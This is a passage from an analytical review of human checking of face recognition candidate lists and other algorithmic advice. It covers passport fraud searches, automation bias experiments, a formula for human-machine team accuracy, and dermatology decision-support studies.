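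Yuen also tested a way to learn more when someone rejects a line-up. After answering, students rated how confident they were that each remaining face was *not* the culprit. These ratings help distinguish someone who thinks all six faces are clearly wrong from someone who has doubts about one of them. Yuen measured the benefit with the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that the answers point more strongly to a randomly chosen guilty suspect than to a randomly chosen innocent one. It was 0.79 for the line-up answers alone, 0.83 with the ratings, and 0.85 for single photographs. Rating fifty candidates would be tedious, but a reviewer could rate the five closest.

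### Adding faces of people known to be innocent

Fillers in a line-up can protect an innocent suspect even if witnesses don't reject line-ups more often. They draw some wrong picks away from the suspect, and picking a filler doesn't incriminate anyone. Psychologists call this *filler siphoning*. Yuen describes an earlier fingerprint experiment in which fillers protected innocent suspects this way, although people rejected no more of the target-absent sets than before.

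A police candidate list has no fillers, and Yuen's results show how much this matters. With single photographs, 82% of the suspects whom students picked were guilty. With six photographs the figure depends on who the other five people are:

- If they are fillers, and an innocent suspect is no more likely to attract a pick than they are, 85% of the suspects picked are guilty.
- If the innocent suspect is one of the more plausible faces, of which there were about three in each line-up, the figure is 74%.
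- If all six are suspects, as on a candidate list, it is 54%.

The last figure is still too high, because it leaves out wrong picks from line-ups that included the culprit. With those added, about 45% of picks would be correct (65 out of 65 + 59 + 22).

If police forces followed Stewart and Kukucka's proposal to add known-innocent faces, they could estimate how often reviewers pick an innocent person. Suppose that 10 of the 50 faces on each list are known-innocent and resemble the probe as closely as the others do. If reviewers pick one of those ten in 4% of searches, they are probably picking an innocent person from the other forty in about 16%. Without the ten faces, the force would see only a series of leads that came to nothing, which can also happen when the reviewer picked the right person.

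The ten faces would do little to protect anyone, though, since four in five false picks would still fall on the other forty people. Fillers protect better at a later stage, when a reviewer has nominated one candidate and a second person checks the choice. The second person could see the nominee among five people known to be innocent, without knowing which of the six had been nominated. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* tested this arrangement with fingerprints and found that using fillers only for verification reduced incorrect matches without straining resources. *Comparing the Defendant to Images of the Culprit* proposes something similar for trials in which jurors may have to decide whether the defendant is the person in a video. People with no part in the trial would make the comparison, and fillers would be included.

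It is hard to find fillers who look enough like the culprit. The research assistants who built Yuen's line-ups tried to make them fair, yet on average only about three of the six faces were plausible choices. On that basis, an innocent suspect was slightly more likely to be wrongly picked from a line-up (23%) than when shown alone (20%). A face search makes the problem worse, because the nominee may be the closest look-alike among millions of people, and any filler chosen by hand will probably look less like the probe. The other candidates on the list would look similar enough, but the police do not know that they are innocent.

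Software could generate artificial faces that are closer look-alikes. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* tried this, but every line-up in its test with people included the suspect they were looking for, so the test did not measure how often the artificial faces would protect an innocent person.

### Eight faces from a passport system

White and colleagues tested whether people would reject every face on a list produced by software used for passport checks. When someone applies for an Australian passport, the system searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name, which would suggest fraud, and an officer checks the closest matches. The study used photographs of 1,224 applicants in its first experiment and 720 in its second, all of whom had agreed to the use of their pictures in research. For each applicant, the software found the eight most similar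 strangers among more than a million people. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar stranger with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. They then shuffled the eight faces so that position gave no hint.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists within an hour, with no time limit on any single list. They were right on 45.1% of lists for applicants in their forties, 41.1% for those aged 14 to 22 and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. The two photographs of each child were on average 6.2 years apart, compared with 9.7 years for the adults, but children's faces change faster.

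The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff, and allowed 18 seconds for each of 180 lists:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport reviewers, who check about 60 such lists on a normal working day, scored lower than the 50% they would have got by answering "none" every time.

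White and colleagues plot the rates of correct rejection in a graph and describe errors as about equally common on lists with and without the applicant. This implies that students and reviewers correctly rejected roughly half of the lists without the applicant and picked a stranger from the rest. Examiners' error rate on those lists was 25 percentage points lower, so they must have correctly rejected around 70%. All these groups probably did better than Stewart and Kukucka's participants in the score task, a quarter of whom chose "none", though the faces, the number of candidates and the mix of lists all differed.

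When the applicant was on the list, examiners found them 18 percentage points more often than the others did and picked a wrong face 20 points less often. They answered "none" by mistake about as often as everyone else. Examiners were better at telling similar faces apart, and they correctly answered "none" more often when the applicant was missing, without being more reluctant to choose a face in general.

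The size of the gallery probably explains part of the difficulty. In three earlier experiments that Yuen reanalysed, people looking at ten faces made a false pick on only 21% to 33% of target-absent trials. White and colleagues suggest that software searching millions of photographs finds closer look-alikes than researchers do by hand. An unexpected result in their data supports this. People were slightly more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), mainly because they made fewer false picks. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had a larger pool of possible look-alikes for Caucasian applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and differences in the software's accuracy between groups could also explain the result.

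White and colleagues conclude that the whole system is about half as accurate as tests of the software alone suggest. The warning is reasonable, but the calculation is rough because the 50% error rate combines missed applicants with false picks from lists that did not contain the applicant, and only missed applicants lower the chance of catching a fraud. The 18-second limit may also have reduced the examiners' accuracy, since they normally spend far longer on a comparison.

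### Who is good at rejecting lists

The examiners' results show that people can do much better, but not how to get more people to that level. There were only seven examiners, and they differed from the reviewers in training, daily work and perhaps natural ability. Years of employment made no measurable difference in either group, while individual scores in the whole group of staff ranged from 20% to 85%. Practice without feedback seems to teach people little. Stewart and Kukucka cite later research in which professional examiners made more cautious decisions than novices, which would help to protect innocent people. But most users of face recognition are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training.

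One alternative is to choose people who are naturally good at the task. Balsdon and colleagues gave 114 students a version of the passport task with four candidates, along with standard tests of face matching and face memory. A week later the students did the passport task again with new faces. Those who had scored well above average on the first day's tests were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Most of this difference came from fewer false alarms (13.1%, compared with 20.8% for the whole group), as their hit rate was only slightly higher (78.1%, compared with 74.5%). The passport task itself predicted later performance better than either standard test, so an agency would do well to test applicants on the work they will do.

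Combining several people's judgments helped more. Averaging the ratings of three randomly chosen students raised the area under the curve from 0.873 to 0.941, and with three high scorers it reached 0.963. Going beyond eight people brought almost no further benefit. Balsdon and colleagues suspect that averaging works partly by balancing someone who picks too readily against someone who rejects too readily. The students had judged the faces independently, so the result supports sending a doubtful list to a second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer. It may not apply to three officers discussing the list together, since the most confident one might persuade the others.

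No selection test can make up for a picture without enough detail. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 untrained people to compare 320 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair was clear, and the other had 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes. Participants could answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers chose pairs that were difficult for an algorithm, as the faces on a candidate list would be.

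| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's average certainty | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Merino and colleagues describe the people's score at 5 pixels as below chance. That is misleading if "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, as it appears to have done, because someone who answered "unsure" every time would have scored zero. However, the certainty score gave full marks for "yes" and "no", half marks for the "probably" answers and none for "unsure", so an average of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure". Even if that many were, the remaining answers were right only about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

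People could press a button to say they were unsure, but they used it too little. They also spent less time on the worst pictures, about 4.5 seconds compared with 5.8 on the best. At 10 pixels, the algorithm still separated the pairs well while people were guessing, which is a particular problem for a system that relies on human checking. A reviewer given such a picture could be just as confident rejecting a correct candidate as accepting a wrong one. If the police set a minimum resolution for human comparison and checked it automatically, they would no longer depend on reviewers to admit that a picture was too poor to judge.

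### One match in 400 searches

Half of the lists in the passport experiment contained the applicant. Matches are much rarer in real passport searches, since White and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. Suppose that one list in 400 contains a match and that reviewers pick someone from 30% of the others. Even if they never miss a real match, they will make about 120 false picks (0.3 × 399) for each correct one, so fewer than 1% of their picks will be correct.

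For an officer who checks 60 lists a day, that means about 18 false picks a day and one real match every week or so. The passport reviewers in the experiment did worse than 30%. Their false-pick rate of roughly half would produce about 200 false picks for each possible true one. For half of all picks to be correct, reviewers who find 50% of real matches could make only one false pick in about 800 lists.

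When a reviewer in a passport office flags a case, specialist examiners check it before anyone is accused. The cases they receive include 120 innocent applicants and at most one fraud. If the examiners wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent applicants, six innocent people would come under suspicion alongside at most one real fraud. The examiners therefore need a far lower error rate than the 20% that Yuen found for students comparing single photographs.

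Experienced officers probably don't pick someone from 30% of their lists. People adjust to how often a match occurs, as Baker and Bindemann's participants did, so an officer who almost never finds a match will come to expect "none" and should make fewer false picks. The same expectation makes a real match easier to overlook. White and colleagues mention laboratory studies of identity checks in which checkers detected a smaller share of mismatches when only 10% of people did not match their photographs than when mismatches were common. In a passport search, matches are rare, so officers would be likely to miss them.

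When real matches are rare, officers could make fewer picks of both kinds, true and false, and most of their picks could still be wrong. Suppose that rarity reduces the rate of false picks from 30% to 5% and the chance of finding a real match from 60% to 40%. In 400 searches that include one fraud, officers would make about 20 false picks and an average of 0.4 true ones, or 50 false picks for every true one. They would miss 60% of frauds. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because an officer who always answered "none" would be right 99.75% of the time without catching any fraud.

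Advice from accurate software may help people notice rare cases. Mueller and colleagues gave participants an algorithm's verdicts on pairs of faces, only 10% of which were mismatches, and found that the advice helped but could also bias them. A candidate list gives weaker help because it always contains the closest faces available, so an officer cannot tell just from receiving a list that it is the one in 400.

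White and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by inserting known matches into officers' everyday lists. If one list in twenty contained such a match, an officer would see about three a day and sixty a month, enough to estimate their hit rate to within about 13 percentage points. The inserted matches would also give officers regular practice in finding matches, and feedback when they missed one. But matches would appear about twenty times as often as real fraud does, which might make officers more willing to pick strangers. The office would need to count false picks before and after the change, and insert fewer matches if false picks rose.

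## When people overrule the machine, and whether they are right

A police force that counts only how often officers overrule the software cannot tell which officers are improving on it. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 searches in which the software's first answer is right 950 times, and each overrules it 60 times. The first overrules 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the second overrules 20 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If four in five of their replacements for wrong answers are right, the first officer finishes with 926 right answers and the second with 962. Either would have had 950 by accepting every answer.

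### The accuracy of a person and a machine together

Four quantities determine how well the two do as a team:

- *p*, how often the machine's answer is right
- *a*, how often the person overrules a right answer
- *b*, how often the person overrules a wrong answer
- *c*, how often the person's replacement for a wrong answer is right

The final answer can be right in two ways. Either the machine is right and the person leaves its answer alone, which happens in p(1 − a) of cases, or the machine is wrong and the person both overrules it and finds the right answer, which happens in (1 − p)bc of cases. Adding the two gives

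team accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)bc

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and a person overrules half of its wrong answers and replaces 80% of those correctly. If the person also overrules 5% of the right answers, the team scores 90.25% + 2% = 92.25%, which is worse than the machine alone. If the person catches the same mistakes but overrules only 1% of the right answers, the team scores 94.05% + 2% = 96.05%.

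The team beats the machine only if (1 − p)bc is greater than pa. With these figures, the person can overrule no more than about 2.1% of the right answers. If the person overruled 5% of them but corrected every one of the machine's mistakes, the team would score 95.25%, barely better than the machine alone. The limit gets stricter as the machine improves. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the same person can overrule only about one right answer in 250 before the team does worse than the machine.

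When the task is to say whether two photographs show the same person, c (the share of justified overrides that end in the correct answer) is 100%, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer has only one other answer to give. On a candidate list, c is lower, because a reviewer who rightly rejects the first candidate can still choose a wrong replacement. Experiments with pairs therefore can't measure this kind of error.

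In some searches, the machine is also easy to beat. If the right person is usually missing and the first candidate is right only 20% of the time, a reviewer with a = 5%, b = 50% and c = 80% raises accuracy from 20% to 51%, but nearly half of the answers are still wrong.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which may not suit the people affected by them. In the example that gave 92.25%, the person corrects 20 of the machine's mistakes in every 1,000 cases and adds 47.5 of their own. The review is still worthwhile if correcting one of the machine's mistakes prevents more harm than about 2.4 new mistakes cause.

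A single figure for p may not show which answers should be overruled. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) gives the European border agency's limits for automatic passport gates, which should wrongly accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a gate at both limits would let one impostor through and reject about 50,000 genuine travellers in a million crossings. An officer who overruled every rejection without looking would be right 98% of the time, but would also admit the 999 impostors the gate had stopped.

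### Made-up verdicts on pairs of faces

Several experiments have measured how often people overrule right and wrong advice about faces. Participants see two photographs with one verdict, "same" or "different", so the experiments test a single suggestion, not a ranked list.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments, each with 30 students, as an analogy for the work of officers who supervise passport gates. Each student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. An on-screen label gave the right verdict for 60% of the pairs, gave the wrong one for 20%, and read "unresolved" for the rest. In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students that some labels were wrong and to check each pair carefully.

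| Instruction and type of pair | Right verdict overruled | Wrong verdict followed | Errors when "unresolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, same person | 19% | 28% | 24% |
| Ignore the labels, different people | 31% | 39% | 37% |
| Check carefully, same person | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Check carefully, different people | 30% | 52% | 31% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others, because a student who gives the same wrong answer as the label may have made the mistake unaided. Among students told to ignore the labels, wrong labels added only a few percentage points to the error rate without labels. Among those told to check them, a wrong "same" label raised the share who accepted two different people as one from 31% to 52%. Telling students to check the machine's work carefully was clearly not enough to protect them. It may even have done more harm than telling them to ignore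 the machine, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

In the third experiment, the labels contained no mistakes until the last 70 pairs, and students learned the right answer after each of the first 70. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for pairs showing the same person, and 39 points lower for pairs showing different people. The second figure is less reliable because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that block, for 30 answers in all. Still, students made more errors on wrongly labelled pairs than students in the first experiment did. People may be less prepared for bad advice after a long run of good advice, which officers who use accurate software will often get.

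Fysh and Bindemann do not compare the students with the labels alone, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The labels were right 75% of the time when they gave a verdict. In the second experiment, students were right on about 79% of those pairs and about 74% of the pairs with no verdict. The combination therefore did slightly better than either the labels or the students alone.

This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers assigned the wrong labels without regard to how hard each pair was to judge. When a real algorithm accepts an impostor, it is usually because the two faces are very similar, and people find those pairs hard too.

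Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a verdict affects a person's judgment. They gave 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw no verdicts. The others saw verdicts that were right half the time and supposedly came from a computer or another person.

| Verdict shown | Same person: answered "same" | Different people: answered "same" | Overall accuracy |
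|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

The volunteers overruled a correct "same" verdict 28% of the time and a correct "different" verdict 17% of the time. They followed a wrong "same" 25% of the time and a wrong "different" 34% of the time, if "not sure" counts as "different". They were clearly more accurate than the verdicts, which were no better than chance, but no more accurate than people who saw no verdict. It made no difference whether the verdict came from a computer or a person.

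Howard and colleagues found that a "same" label made people accept a weaker resemblance as a match, and a "different" label made them demand a stronger one. They found no clear sign that labels made people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. That decline would be expected if labels drew attention away from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann had suggested they might.

If advice changes how much resemblance a person requires, a reviewer can study every face and still be swayed. This affects the case for ranked lists, which assumes that people will catch more mistakes if the design makes them look at the images. The evidence is limited to 12 pairs and one suggestion at a time, but it is a reason to measure reviewers' decisions as well as how long they look.

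### Advice from an accurate machine

In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, members of the British public judged whether two faces showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs without help and then another 84 with a real algorithm's verdict on the screen, introduced by the words "Computer says". Half of the pairs showed the same person. The algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed its verdict on a few. In most versions, these were the pairs that were hardest for it. The researchers always asked participants to correct the algorithm when they thought it was wrong, and in four of the five experiments told them how accurate it was.

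| Advice | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity value | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict from a less accurate machine | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with its accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

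With the machine's help, people were about 7 to 10 points more accurate, but they were still 7 to 14 points less accurate than the machine alone. For the version in the first row, the formula shows that they must have overruled between about 14% and 17% of the machine's right verdicts (a), whatever share of its mistakes they caught. To do better than the machine, they could have overruled at most 2.4% of its right verdicts, even if they had caught every mistake.

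People also followed some of the machine's wrong verdicts. In the first version, a wrong verdict lowered their accuracy by an average of 15 points on pairs of different people and 5 points on pairs of the same person, compared with judging the same pairs without help. These averages come from only four pairs.

The most surprising result is in the fifth row. Carragher and Hancock put the machine's mistakes on pairs that should have been easy, which people working alone had judged correctly about 96% of the time. If participants had corrected those mistakes at the same rate and accepted the machine's other answers, they would have scored over 99%. The researchers had predicted that this team would beat its machine, but the team scored 82.9%, and accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the machine's verdict was wrong.

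Two other groups received verdicts from a machine that was right only 54.8% of the time. They did about as well as they had alone, even when they did not know how poor the machine was. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people did not follow the verdicts uncritically and could to some degree sense how good the machine was. That may be true, but the totals don't prove it. When advice is right about half the time, the help from right verdicts and the harm from wrong ones roughly cancel out. This happened with Howard and colleagues' volunteers, even though the verdicts had clearly changed their answers.

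The participants earned £2.50 however well they did, so they had little at stake. The instructions also told them still to give their own decision, and some may have felt that the researchers didn't want them to copy the machine. A border officer might overrule the machine less often for either reason. Even so, the rate would have to fall from about 15% to under 2.4% before the officer could improve on the best of these machines.

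Mueller and colleagues removed the artificial mistakes and made impostors rare. Only 16 of their 160 pairs of faces showed different people, and the pairs reflected London's ethnic mix. People in a pilot test judged the pairs correctly only 64% of the time on average, while the algorithm judged all of them correctly. Participants knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests and that about one pair in ten would not match. They rated each pair without help, then rated the pair again after seeing the algorithm's answer.

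The machine was never wrong in this experiment, so anyone could have scored 100% by copying it, but nobody did. Every override was a mistake, and with no machine errors to catch, the experiment can't show whether these people would have caught one.

Mueller and colleagues also compared two forms of advice in separate experiments. In one, 54 people saw a similarity score, and in the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved by about the same amount in both. People who saw scores changed their ratings less when the score was close to the machine's threshold. Those who saw only verdicts changed their ratings by about the same amount whether or not the machine's decision was close. They were also more willing to answer "match", which led them to miss more of the rare mismatches.

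Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score. This makes sense for passport checks, where the score concerns one pair and the threshold gives it meaning. It is less clearly right for a candidate list, where the software chose every face for its high score. The comparison is also weak because the researchers ran the two versions one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them.

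People's general trust in AI did not predict how far they followed the machine or how well they did with it. Those who were better at matching faces without help used its advice somewhat better. Mueller and colleagues also cite later research in which some participants scored perfectly with a machine's help, so there are a few people who know when to overrule it and when not to, which the averages don't show.

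### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person saw ten images of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

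In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the image had enough detail to check that advice, the public switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing.

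Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft. In five practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who cannot identify the aircraft may be right to take advice. The statistical model included each person's practice score, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken part in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used AI chatbots.

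The study gives no usable figure for how often people overruled correct advice. It reports "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not switch when the advice was correct, even those who had already given the correct answer. The cadets' accuracy also can't be compared with a machine's, because the researchers made up the advice.

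### Judging before seeing the advice

The aircraft experiment and the one by Mueller and colleagues both made people answer before they saw the machine's answer. Designers call a step like this *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the problem before they see an answer they could agree with. Like revealing likeness scores late, it also leaves a record of whether the advice changed the person's answer. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, the label was on the screen from the start, so nobody can tell which individual errors it caused.

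Neither experiment shows that judging first reduces automation bias, because neither had a group that saw the advice immediately. They do show that the problem remains. Some people in the aircraft experiment changed a right answer to a wrong one, and all of Mueller and colleagues' participants ended with some wrong answers even though the machine had just given them the right ones.

Judging first did not fully protect people from the machine's influence either. Among those who saw only verdicts, the ratings they gave *before* seeing the machine's answer shifted towards "match" early in the session, perhaps because they had seen that answer repeatedly and come to expect it. The faces could also have caused some of the shift, since nine pairs in ten did match, and a separate group that worked without a machine was about as ready to answer "match". But an officer who uses the same software every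 day will learn which answer it usually gives, and can bring that expectation to a case before seeing any advice.

Kokje and colleagues' experiment with delayed advice is still the closest to a direct comparison. In it, people overruled the machine more often both when it was wrong (b) and when it was right (a). If the task is to compare a pair of faces and the machine is right 95% of the time, raising b from 50% to 70% adds one percentage point to the team's accuracy, but raising a by just over one percentage point cancels that gain. Having people judge before they see the machine's answer is therefore most promising where the machine is often wrong, or where following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

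Another way to use an independent first judgment is to combine it with the machine's score by formula, without showing the person the machine's answer. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a weighted average of this kind was more accurate than either the people or the algorithm. The person cannot be swayed by an answer they have not seen, or wrongly overrule it. But they also cannot stop a glaring mistake, such as a match between a man and a woman, unless they can report it, and Carragher and Hancock say that any such system would need a way for them to do so.

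### The effort of correcting a mistake

People may notice that a suggestion is wrong and accept it anyway because correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. They asked 2,784 American adults to read carbon dioxide emissions from ten tables in company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. A week earlier, the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in what looked like a separate survey.

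The researchers varied three things at random, which made eight groups. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some people only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Only some people could earn a bonus for good work.

People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong suggestions. A small bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, so it did not make up for the extra work. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any other factor measured, including age and other demographics. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the mistakes and were more accurate overall. Mueller and colleagues found no link between trust and performance, but their machine was never wrong, so scepticism could not have helped.

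The task used tables, not images, and people could find the right figure by looking for it. If a system required an officer who rejected a face to enter another name, the officer would usually have to guess or accept a candidate, much as "Other" made people guess in the labelling experiment. The result therefore supports a one-click "none is correct" button with an optional box for another name.

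Making rejection more laborious may deter bad overrides as well as good ones. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, and people who overrule a wrong answer choose the right one 80% of the time. With an easy reject button, people overrule 60% of the machine's wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, and 94.55% of the final answers are right. If a more laborious procedure cuts those rates to 40% and 1%, people catch fewer of the machine's mistakes, but 95.65% of the final answers are right. An agency deciding whether to make rejection easier has to count both kinds of override.

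Rejecting a candidate list can take more work than picking from it, even if the reviewer can reject it with a simple button. A reviewer who sees a plausible face in third place can pick it and stop, while one who wants to reject the list properly has to look at all fifty. Rejection can also create more work afterwards. The Dutch fingerprint procedure, for example, requires a second search when an examiner finds no match, which gives a tired examiner a reason to settle for a doubtful candidate.

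Beck and colleagues point out that when every answer takes the same amount of work, people can't save effort by choosing one over another. A police force could make the work more equal by requiring a short reason for every pick or rejection and by giving the second search to someone else.

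## Evidence from medical images, species identification and historical photographs

Someone comparing two strangers' faces usually has only the pictures to go on. A dermatologist also knows how a disease develops, a naturalist knows which beetles live nearby, and a collector of old portraits can look up a soldier's service record. Such knowledge should make it easier to notice a wrong suggestion and supply a better answer. The stakes also differ, because an unsure doctor can order a biopsy before treating anyone, and misidentifying a soldier in an old portrait does not risk sending the wrong person to prison, as misidentifying a criminal suspect can.

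### Probabilities or similar pictures

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 systematic review, lists studies in which software gave doctors the three most likely diagnoses, a probability for every disease, a single probability of cancer, or pictures of similar lesions. In 2020, researchers at the Medical University of Vienna and elsewhere published an experiment that compared the last three.

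The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and 169 of them were dermatologists. They diagnosed batches of 28 photographs, first unaided and then with one form of help. Each batch contained four examples of each of seven skin conditions, from melanoma to harmless moles. The right answer was therefore always among the seven, and participants never had to recognize that none of the options was correct.

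Seeing a probability for each condition raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The probability of cancer did not help, which is unsurprising because it doesn't show which of the seven conditions a patient has. Similar pictures did not help either, although they are the closest equivalent to the candidates in a face search. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case when they had similar pictures and 4.6 seconds when they had probabilities. They enlarged few of the pictures, and fewer as the session went on.

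This result counts against the idea that showing people a set of candidates makes them compare the candidates. But the experiment put similar pictures at a disadvantage, because the software showed the four closest pictures from each condition, however unlikely that condition was. Participants had to infer from 28 pictures what they could read directly from the probabilities. Showing the closest pictures overall might have worked better.

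The classifier alone was right 77.7% of the time, averaged over the seven conditions, so a typical participant shown probabilities did about as well as the software. Combining people and software clearly beat the software alone only when the researchers pooled many people's answers with the software's, by 81.0% to 76.9% on a set of 600 images.

The lower-ranked candidates affected people's decisions. Participants who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to the software's first choice, but those who disagreed with that choice tended to keep their own diagnosis if the software had ranked it second or third. A ranked list can therefore reassure someone who is right to disagree, but not when the software makes its worst mistakes and ranks the correct diagnosis near the bottom.

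Experts changed their diagnoses less often than the least experienced participants did (14.7% compared with 26.0%). When experts disagreed with the software's first choice, they switched to it 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly each person answered, which is a rough measure. Confident experts gained nothing from the software, while unconfident ones gained about 13 percentage points.

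In a further experiment with 155 people, the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong condition came first. Genuine probabilities had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, and the false ones lowered it by 6.3. Experts lost accuracy too. More people probably adopted a wrong suggestion than the loss implies, because switching from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't lower accuracy. But these random mistakes, like the wrong labels in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, were probably easier to reject than a real classifier's.

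The Vienna team also asked 11 doctors to reconsider lesions they had examined in their own clinics, without telling them they had seen the patients before. When shown the software's probabilities, the doctors changed 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions from removal to monitoring, and did not leave more cancers in place. The numbers are small, but the result shows why a hospital might accept some wrong suggestions to reduce unnecessary operations.

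Later work has changed the model more than the test. In one study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, a 2025 paper, 41 users of the same Vienna training website diagnosed batches of ten photographs from the same public test collection, and each batch again contained only the seven conditions. A newer model may give better advice, but this design cannot show whether doctors notice when the right diagnosis is missing. The 2024 review lists one study closer to practice, in which Muñoz-López and colleagues tried the three-diagnosis format on new teledermatology cases in Chile.

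### When doctors make the list

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, reversed the usual order by asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the software's suggestion. Each doctor looked at a photograph and typed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. If the software's suggestion differed from the doctor's answer, the doctor could keep the list unchanged, add the suggestion to it, or put the suggestion first. The doctor then learned the right answer.

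The experiment included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries, and 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. The main results concern eight diseases, which accounted for most of the photographs. The software's suggestion was right 47% of the time.

| Result on the eight main diseases | Dermatologists | Primary-care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, unaided | 27% | 13% |
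| First diagnosis right, with suggestions | 36% | 22% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list, unaided | 37% | 17% |
| Right disease anywhere on the list, with suggestions | 60% | 47% |

Wrong suggestions did little measurable harm. They lowered the accuracy of first diagnoses by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. When all three of their own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists put a wrong suggestion first 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%.

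The 2% figure may understate how readily doctors abandoned correct diagnoses. It appears to be a share of all cases with a wrong suggestion, including the many in which the doctor's first diagnosis was not correct. If dermatologists were initially right in 27% of all cases with a wrong suggestion, they could have abandoned up to about 7% of their correct diagnoses. If primary-care doctors were initially right in 13%, they could have abandoned up to about 15%.

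The "add" button let doctors choose whether to accept a suggestion. With suggestions, the average number of wrong diagnoses on a dermatologist's list rose only from 1.40 to 1.58, while the right disease appeared on many more lists. This trade-off is often worthwhile in medicine, because a test can settle which diagnosis is right. Dermatologists' detection rate for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can resemble a harmless rash, rose from 18% to 26%, and they still correctly ruled it out in 99% of other cases.

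Some doctors received a second version of the software, in which the researchers had corrected enough mistakes to make it right 84% of the time. Nobody told the doctors how accurate their version was. On 236 photographs, both versions gave the same suggestion, yet doctors with the better version accepted it more often. With that version, dermatologists changed their lists in 47% of those cases rather than 40%, and primary-care doctors in 61% rather than 54%. The doctors had evidently learned from the feedback on other photographs how far to trust the software, but those with the better version trusted its wrong suggestions more as well as its right ones.

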